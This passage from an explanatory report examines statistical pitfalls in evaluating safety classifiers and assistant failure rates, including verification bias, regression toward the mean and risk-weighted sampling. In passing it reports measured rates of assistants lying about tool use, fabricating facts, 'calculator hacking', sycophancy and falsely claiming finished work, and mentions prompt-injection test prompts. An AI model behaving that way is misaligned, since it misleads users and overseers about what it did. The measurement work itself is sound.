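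Lin and colleagues say they computed the results on the human-labelled part of the test set, but one row of their table is inconsistent with this. It gives HateBERT, another classifier, a recall of 77.3% and a *precision* (the share of flagged items that are toxic) of 6.3%. The test set is a random half of the data, so it should contain about 360 toxic messages. At that recall and precision, HateBERT must have flagged about 4,400 messages, but only about 2,800 in that half would have human labels. This row, at least, seems to include messages that the researchers assumed were non-toxic.

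Perspective's recall is the same either way, since the low-scoring messages never count as toxic. HateBERT's precision changes, because every low-scoring message it flags counts as a false alarm even though no one has read it. Most of these flags probably are false alarms, but a classifier that caught toxic messages Perspective missed would get a lower precision for doing so.

### Verification bias

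Evaluators often label everything a classifier flags and only some of the rest. If they then compute error rates as though the labelled items were a random sample, the estimates have *verification bias*. The name comes from medicine, where doctors are more likely to order a definitive test for patients who screen positive.

Two error rates are affected. *Sensitivity* is another name for recall, and *specificity* is the share of harmless items that the classifier doesn't flag. Suppose the evaluator with 100,000 responses labels all 5,000 flagged ones and a random 1,000 of the others. On average, the labels look like this:

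| | Labelled responses | All responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 250 | 250 |
| Harmful and not flagged | 18 | 1,750 |
| Harmless and flagged | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Harmless and not flagged | 982 | 93,250 |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 12.5% |
| Specificity | 17% | 95% |
| Precision | 5% | 5% |

The weak classifier appears to catch nearly all of the harm because the evaluator labelled every harmful response the classifier flagged but only about 1% of those it missed. The same imbalance also makes it appear to flag most harmless responses. Precision is correct because it is calculated only from flagged responses, all of which were labelled.

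Colin Begg, a biostatistician, and Robert Greenes, a physician, published a correction in 1983. It uses the harmful share among flagged and unflagged items, which the labels estimate correctly, and combines these shares in proportion to how many items the classifier flagged. Let q be the flagged share of the population, a the harmful share of flagged items and b the harmful share of unflagged items. Then

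sensitivity = a·q / [a·q + b·(1 − q)],

specificity = (1 − b)(1 − q) / [(1 − b)(1 − q) + (1 − a)·q].

Here q is 0.05, a is 0.05 and b is 0.0184. The sensitivity is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0175), or 12.5%, and the specificity is 95%. Weighting each flagged label by 1 and each unflagged label by 95 gives the same result.

Almost all the uncertainty in the corrected sensitivity comes from the 18 or so harmful responses among the 1,000. A 95% interval would run from about 9% to 20%, so the evaluator could be sure that the classifier misses most harmful responses but would not know the exact share.

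The correction requires that, among items with the same classifier result, harmful and harmless ones are equally likely to be chosen for labeling. Suppose the 1,000 unflagged responses were ones that users had reported, and 30% of them were harmful. The formula would then underestimate sensitivity at 0.9%, because it would imply 28,500 missed harmful responses. The naive calculation would overestimate it at 250/(250 + 300), or 45%.

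### ROC curves on selected data

A classifier's sensitivity and specificity depend on its threshold, so researchers often plot one against the other for every possible threshold, which gives a *ROC curve*. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Randomly removing harmful or harmless items doesn't change the area, which makes it popular for data with an unnatural balance of the two. Selecting items by score does change the area.

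In *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, Cook (2017) measured the effect in simulations where half of all items were positive. He drew 1,000 items at a time, kept the 500 that a classifier scored highest and computed the area under the ROC curve on those. In one set of runs, he selected items using the score of the classifier under test. In another, he used a different classifier, whose score was unrelated to the tested classifier's score but had a correlation of 0.7 with the underlying tendency to be positive.

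| Tested classifier's correlation with that tendency | Area, random test set | Area, set it chose itself | Area, set chosen by the unrelated classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.590 | 0.553 | 0.619 |
| 0.5 | 0.730 | 0.643 | 0.804 |
| 0.7 | 0.830 | 0.719 | 0.936 |

When a classifier chooses the test set, its own area under the ROC curve falls because of range restriction, which also lowers correlations. An unrelated classifier's area rises because the selected items all score high on the classifier that chose them, so whether an item is positive depends more on the signal that the unrelated classifier detects. For example, if an old classifier with a correlation of 0.7 chose the test set, its area is 0.719, while a worse, unrelated replacement with a correlation of 0.5 has an area of 0.804.

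Selection can also make a new classifier's result too low. When the score used for selection combined the tested classifier's score with other useful information, the area fell from 0.830 to 0.683. An evaluator who doesn't know how the old and new scores are related therefore can't tell whether the new classifier's result is too high or too low.

Cook's correction assumes that the scores and the underlying tendency follow bell curves. It estimates their correlation from the selected items and uses it to draw the ROC curve. The corrected areas under the curve averaged 0.830, matching the random sample, when the data were selected by the tested classifier's own score, and 0.779 when they were selected by the combined score. His simulated data followed the assumed bell curves exactly, but safety scores that pile up near zero don't. If the labels come from a probability sample, the evaluator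 can avoid this assumption by computing weighted sensitivity and specificity at each threshold. Cook wrote that there seemed to be no existing work on evaluating classifiers with nonrandom data, although Begg and Greenes had treated the single-threshold case more than 30 years earlier.

### Prompt labels and harmful responses

Many safety test sets consist of prompts that look harmful, but the evaluator wants to know whether the responses are harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts from four public sources to seven open models and had a language model judge the responses. The sources labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the 41,944 judged responses were harmful.

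*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two sets of labels, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On 1,050 prompt-response pairs that two people also labelled, the kappa between prompt label and response label was 0.27 using the judge's labels, and 0.24 and 0.17 using each person's. The agreement was therefore weak whether the judge or a person did the labelling.

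The judge marked 163 of those 1,050 pairs as harmful, whereas a random sample of the same size from the corpus would contain about 38. The kappa over the whole corpus was only 0.06.

The prompt label is useful for finding harmful responses even though kappa is near zero. The published totals imply that about 97% of the harmful responses came from malicious prompts, which drew a harmful response 6.7% of the time, compared with roughly 0.25% for benign prompts. Agreement is low mainly because models answered most malicious prompts safely. A set chosen by this label would contain nearly all the harmful responses in the corpus, but its harm rate would be almost twice the corpus average, and the corpus itself probably has a far higher share of malicious prompts than ordinary traffic.

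The labels also measure different things. About five in six of the malicious prompts came from collections of *prompt injections*, which try to override a system's instructions but don't necessarily ask for anything dangerous. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. Prompt labels specifically for dangerous requests might agree better with the responses.

If 1% of prompts in ordinary traffic were malicious and both harm rates stayed the same, about four fifths of harmful responses would come from benign prompts, and a set chosen by prompt harmfulness would miss them all. This estimate is fragile because it depends on roughly 50 flagged responses in the corpus, all of which could be errors if the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 400.

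Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 made at least one model respond harmfully, but only 18 made all seven do so, and 159 affected a single model. A set built from an earlier model's failures is therefore a poor guide to how often another model will fail. Some of the variation between models is chance, because each model answered each prompt only once. For example, if every model had an independent 50% chance of failing on a prompt, all seven would fail on it less than 1% of the time. Separating differences between models from this randomness would require repeated responses to each prompt.

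### Reweighting a benchmark to rarer harm

Unsafe examples often make up a third or more of a safety benchmark. An evaluator can check whether a result depends on that balance by reweighting the examples. To imitate a population in which 5% of items are unsafe, the evaluator weights each unsafe example by 5% divided by the benchmark's unsafe share, and each safe example by 95% divided by its safe share.

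Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested seven models that classify images, or images with text, as safe or unsafe. They used two benchmarks, in which 38% and 43% of examples were unsafe, and reweighted each so that unsafe examples made up 25%, 10% and 5%. At each level, they compared the score from one selected prompt wording with the average score over 15 wordings.

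On *log loss*, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, averaging was clearly better in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark at the original balance, and in 12 when 5% of examples were unsafe. On *calibration error*, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, the number of combinations where averaging was clearly better fell from 12 to 10, and the number where it was clearly worse rose from 2 to 4. For one Llama model, averaging had a calibration error 0.200 lower than the single wording when 43% of the benchmark's examples were unsafe, but 0.066 higher when 5% were. The scoring method that looks better on a benchmark rich in unsafe examples can therefore be worse calibrated when harm is rare.

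Weng and colleagues didn't reweight precision, but their published error rates allow the calculation. They set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe examples in the training data. With the wording that caught the most unsafe examples within that limit, the models on average flagged 30.7% of unsafe and 5.9% of safe examples in UnsafeBench, the benchmark they had tuned on. The same thresholds flagged 35.6% and 16.2% in HoliSafe-Bench, the other benchmark. Applying these averages to different unsafe shares gives:

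| Unsafe share | Precision with UnsafeBench error rates | Precision with HoliSafe-Bench error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original (38% and 43%) | 76% | 62% |
| 25% | 63% | 42% |
| 10% | 37% | 20% |
| 5% | 21% | 10% |

Sensitivity and specificity stay constant down each column because reweighting changes only how much each class counts. Reweighting assumes that the safe and unsafe examples in the benchmark are each as easy to classify as those in the population. The difference between the columns shows how much this assumption can matter. At an unsafe share of 5%, moving to the other benchmark halves the precision, mainly because the classifiers flag nearly three times the share of its safe examples. If a benchmark's builders chose safe examples that look unsafe, reweighting will still overstate the false-alarm rate on ordinary content, and only labels from a random sample of that content can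 correct it.

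## Failure rates in deployed assistants and on platforms

Companies that run assistants and platforms hold their users' traffic, so they can sample it at random. They also keep collections of conversations that went badly. OpenAI has published directly comparable failure rates for the same model from both sources.

### Prompts on which earlier models failed

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, says that OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well. Like the later GPT-5.5 card, it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

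Williams and colleagues report figures for a later model, GPT-5.4, on the similar Challenging Prompts set and on a sample of real ChatGPT responses, both judged by automatic graders. The last column is the ratio of the two rates.

| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 real responses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
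| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

The ratios range from zero to more than 1,200, so an evaluator can't get a usable estimate by dividing every score on the difficult set by the same number. The difficult set also puts the categories in the wrong order. Violent content appears 2.5 times as common as sexual content in that set, but is only one-eighth as common in real use.

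The zero failure rates in some categories are also a problem. Either the set has too few prompts to catch a low failure rate, or GPT-5.4's remaining failures in those categories occur on prompts outside the set.

### Regression toward the mean

Choosing prompts because a model failed on them once can also make the model appear to improve when it hasn't changed. The earlier model, which fails half the time on 8% of prompts and always on 2%, failed on 100% of the prompts chosen this way in the first run and 67% in the second.

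Statisticians call this *regression toward the mean*. Francis Galton described it in the 1880s, after finding that the children of unusually tall parents tend to be closer to average height than their parents are. An extreme result usually reflects some lasting cause and some luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next measurement.

The size of the drop depends on how much of the failure is luck. If p_i is the model's probability of failing on prompt i, then

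failure rate on the second run = average of p_i² ÷ average of p_i = overall rate + between-prompt variance ÷ overall rate.

If an evaluation set keeps only prompts that failed on the first run, the unchanged model's expected failure rate on a second run is the mean failure rate plus the between-prompt variance divided by that mean, which here is 0.06 + 0.0364/0.06 = 0.67. If the model instead had the same 6% chance of failing on every prompt, the between-prompt variance would be zero, and the failure rate would drop from 100% to 6% on the second run without any change to the model. If every prompt always gave the same result, the rate would not drop at all. Keeping only prompts that failed twice in a row shrinks the drop but doesn't remove it, since the unchanged model would then fail on 75% of the set.

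The drop happens only once, so a third run would also give 67%. An evaluator can avoid it by discarding the responses used to select the prompts and running both the old and new models on the set. Even then, the comparison favours the new model, because the set contains the prompts on which the old model reliably fails and omits many on which only the new one does. If the new model had the same mix of prompt types, but the prompts it tends to fail on were unrelated to the old model's, it would fail on 6% of the set and the old model on 67%, even though the two are equally safe overall.

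Newer models don't always score better on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. GPT-5.2-Codex produced disallowed output more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in eight of 12 categories and less often in three. The largest change was in mental health, where the rate fell from 40% to 10%. OpenAI's system card doesn't list the models whose failures went into the set, so readers can't tell whether selection contributed to that fall.

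### Simulating a deployment before release

Williams and colleagues tried to forecast real failure rates by sampling conversations uniformly. They took conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the unreleased model write the next response. A grading model then checked these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about using a tool, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After release, the same grader checked a sample of real responses from the new model.

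The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered their hypotheses and forecasts in advance. After the model's release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The analyses of the earlier models were retrospective.

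The difficult prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, so across three changes of model they can be compared with the simulation in 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts.

That gap comes from five cases; in the other eight, the methods were both right or both wrong. Three of the five concern extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the score is nine out of ten against seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the difficult prompts did slightly better, predicting the direction correctly nine times against eight.

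The simulation's success on extremism may also be partly due to luck. For GPT-5.4 it forecast a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 failures per 100,000 responses. In a sample of 200,000, roughly the number of conversations available from the previous model, that rise would mean two or three flagged responses instead of one or two.

To forecast rates as well as directions, the team had to convert scores on the difficult prompts into real-world rates. For each category, they fitted a line, on a logarithmic scale, to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than these converted estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The p-value had been 0.006 before the team fixed a mistake in the converted estimates. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't describe the result as confirmatory.

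Sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism account for nearly all of the simulation's advantage. In two of these categories, GPT-5.4 scored zero on the difficult prompts, and a line fitted to three points is of little use for converting a score of zero. A better conversion might have narrowed the gap.

### Where the forecasts failed

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail at the same rate as GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test did not support the hypothesis that it would do better (p = 0.66). It beat the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. However, nobody knows before release which categories will change by that much.

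Three categories affected that average most. The rates are per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, while the previous rate would have been a very poor predictor. But the simulation also forecast a large fall in *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The rate tripled instead, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

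The study's headline correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and category. Much of that correlation arises because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, which the previous model's rates would also show.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations in the simulated setting, then compared these answers with its real responses. The conversations came from the right population, so any difference had to come from the setting, such as tools that behaved differently. The setting explained most of the largest errors. If the simulation had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Sampling old conversations uniformly therefore seems to have introduced fairly little error, at least between models released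 a few months apart.

The team also left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data. People may use temporary chats for the requests they least want recorded, in which case the real rates for some harms would be higher.

OpenAI tested its own method on private data with its own graders, so outsiders can't repeat the study. The registered hypotheses and published failures make the study more credible, but they don't solve label error. The same grader judged the simulated and the real responses, so its mistakes affect both the forecast and the measured outcome. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would add 10 per 100,000 to both, and the measured rate for violence was only 13.7 per 100,000. A shared error of that size would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

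### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside evaluators can't sample OpenAI's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how much the users' self-selection and the data's age distort forecasts of failure rates. They drew about 100,000 conversations at random, had five OpenAI models rewrite the last response in each, and compared the failure rates in 19 categories with OpenAI's private figures.

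The estimates were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate 95% of the time, or a factor of about 11 in either direction. An estimate of 10 failures per 100,000 could therefore correspond to a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so such an estimate can separate common failures from very rare ones, but it is too coarse to show whether a new model fails twice as often as the last.

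WildChat was somewhat better for comparing models. Within a category, the models' rankings on WildChat and in real use had an average correlation of 0.57. Using three of the five models, Williams and colleagues found that comparisons on WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The estimates were much worse for six categories related to *agentic* work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks over many steps. These categories include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This figure is hard to interpret because they also report an average error of only 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures must use different averages, and a few extreme misses may account for the 37. A separate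 likelihood-based comparison also found the estimates significantly worse for the agentic categories, so it is more certain that they were worse than by how much.

About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. Reweighting these conversations cannot make them represent hours of work with tools, because that kind of work had almost no chance of being selected.

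Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the two may share that preference.

### The case for difficult prompts

The usual argument for testing on difficult prompts is that uniform sampling finds few failures. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the difficult prompts involving hate, so 1,000 of them would yield about 57 failures. Finding that many in ordinary traffic would take about 146,000 responses.

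The case is even stronger for severe harms that almost never happen. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. Their audit of GPT-5.4's traffic could reliably detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 responses, assuming it catches anything that appears at least ten times. An assistant that gives a billion responses could produce nearly 30,000 examples of a misbehaviour just below that threshold.

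Difficult prompts can't help detect a rare failure that nobody has thought to include, though. The extremism results illustrate this risk, since four successive models had no failures on the evaluation set while real users were encountering a few.

A further argument is that a fixed set compares models fairly even if its failure rates are inflated. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) offers some support. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they could draw out *sycophancy* (flattering or agreeing with users too readily), the company's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, a fall of 64%. The improvement was similar in a random sample of live responses from early tests, where the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

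The simulation study suggests that such agreement may be unusual. When OpenAI moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on difficult prompts rose in all eight categories where it wasn't zero, but the rate in real use fell in four of them. With GPT-5.2, the rate on difficult prompts fell in all eight, but the rate in real use rose in three. One explanation is that failure rates on difficult prompts depend mainly on how cautious a model is in general, while rates in real use also depend on what people ask for. The simulation also wrongly predicted a fall in every category for GPT-5.2.

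A large change on difficult prompts is therefore a good reason to look at real traffic, but a change of a few percentage points is weak evidence of what users will experience.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future studies could get some of both advantages by sampling risky conversations at a higher rate and then correcting for it. Pinterest already measures its content this way.

### Sampling by risk at Pinterest

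Pinterest's safety classifiers affect which items the company labels, but they never supply the labels. In the system that Dobi and colleagues describe, each item's weight in the draw, given in the first section, is C_j × (s_j + ε) at the settings Pinterest uses, where C_j is the item's views, s_j its risk score and ε the small floor. A language model then reads the drawn items and labels them under the company's written policy. If p_j is the item's probability in a single draw and Y_j is 1 for a violation, then

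estimated prevalence = sum of C_j × Y_j/p_j ÷ sum of C_j/p_j.

This is inverse-probability weighting for sampling with replacement. Since p_j is proportional to C_j × (s_j + ε), the view counts cancel, and each drawn item has a weight proportional to 1/(s_j + ε). An item that scores 0.5 counts about a tenth as much as one that scores 0.05, because it was about ten times as likely to be drawn per view.

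Suppose 2% of views go to items that score 0.5, and a fifth of those views are of violating content. The other 98% go to items that score 0.05, and one in 1,000 of those views is of violating content. The true prevalence is 0.5%. If 10,000 items are drawn in proportion to views times score, about 1,700 will be high-scoring, and the sample will contain about 347 violations, or 3.5%. Weighting the sample to correct for the use of scores brings the estimate back to 0.5%. Drawing by views alone would give the same answer on average, but from only 50 violations.

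The gain at Pinterest is similar. Over a year of daily runs, using the risk score made violations of three policies 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as common in the labelled sample. In the company's simulation, described earlier, the score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9%.

The simulated classifier separated violating items from other items well. It gave violating items an average score of 0.8 and other items 0.2, and even in the most degraded version the researchers tried, the averages were 0.5 and 0.29. The simulation therefore doesn't show how much precision a weak score would gain or lose.

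Pinterest also checks on real data that the choice of classifier doesn't shift the estimate. Whenever it replaces the classifier used for sampling, it estimates prevalence with both the old and new scores. The two estimates have not differed noticeably, though the widths of their intervals have differed modestly. Pinterest keeps the estimates themselves confidential, so outsiders can't verify this.

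Weighting doesn't correct wrong labels. In the first section's example, the true prevalence was 0.1%, but the measured prevalence was 0.19% because the judge caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everything else. With those error rates, false alarms outnumber missed violations whenever the true prevalence is below about 1%.

The same error makes improvements look smaller. If the true prevalence halves to 0.05%, the measured figure falls only 24%, from 0.190% to 0.145%. Even with an unchanged labeller and a perfect sample, a team following the trend would conclude that its work had been about half as effective as it was.

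Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected prevalence. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. If the measured prevalence is 0.1%, the first threshold is a false positive rate of about 0.01%. Confirming that a labeller is below that rate takes a lot of human work, because even a labeller that makes no errors must be tested on about 30,000 harmless items.

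A test set rich in borderline items can't replace that work. On Pinterest's expert-labelled set for one policy, the language models tested had false positive rates from 2.7 percentage points below a human reviewer's to 4.5 points above. On ordinary content, differences that large would be far larger than a prevalence of 0.1%. But the set presumably contains many hard cases, so error rates measured on it don't describe everyday content.

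Dobi and colleagues credit Meta with an earlier open-source program, ml_sampler, that combines model scores with probability sampling in the same way. Meta developed it from 2017 to 2020 and archived it in 2021.

A well-designed sample can still give a biased estimate if some of its items are never labelled. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) gives the example of a platform whose reviewers start with the highest-scoring videos to remove bad content quickly. If they run out of time, the unlabelled videos are mostly low-scoring ones, and the average of the finished labels is biased. Weighting by score band removes this bias only if, among videos with similar scores, whether a video was labelled is unrelated to whether it is bad (the ignorability assumption).

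### Reporting accuracy under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. When Wei and colleagues examined the rule in 2024, the European Commission's draft reporting forms included an accuracy rate and an error rate without defining either.

Their example shows how a company could use that freedom. They ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. A filter that removed nothing would have classified 94% correctly.

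They propose that platforms report precision and recall instead, and estimate recall by sampling from score bands. On the news comments, the best designs needed about half as many labels as a simple random sample, while the worst saved no labels. They advise using bands with equal numbers of comments and a pilot sample to decide how to divide the remaining labels among them.

The researchers then tried the method on six Reddit forums, looking for personal attacks in comments from December 2022. They calculated that stratified sampling would reduce the labels needed by 15% to 42%, although they had trained the classifier on a different forum. Estimated recall ranged from 10% on r/politics to 84% on r/legaladvice. These recall estimates are upper limits, because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and counted every removal as a correctly identified attack. On r/legaladvice, moderators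 also remove many comments for being off topic.

The published intervals look too narrow. Wei and colleagues labelled 400 comments per forum and found 28 attacks on r/politics, or 7.0%, with a stated 95% interval of 6.4% to 7.6%. But they also calculate that getting within a fifth of the true value would take 1,033 stratified labels. By that standard, 400 labels should give an interval of roughly 5% to 9%, and recall could be from about 8% to 13%. They describe the finding that r/politics has the worst problem of the six forums as conclusive, but r/AskReddit had 19 attacks among its 400 comments, and chance could explain the difference.

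The proposal by Wei and colleagues leaves open whether a platform should measure all content visible on the site or only the posts that users have reported as illegal. Recall on reported posts is worth knowing because platforms have a legal duty to act on such reports, but it would not show how much harmful material the system misses when nobody complains. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation across Pinterest's policies between the prevalence of violating content and the number of confirmed user reports, which suggests that the amount missed can't be inferred from complaints.
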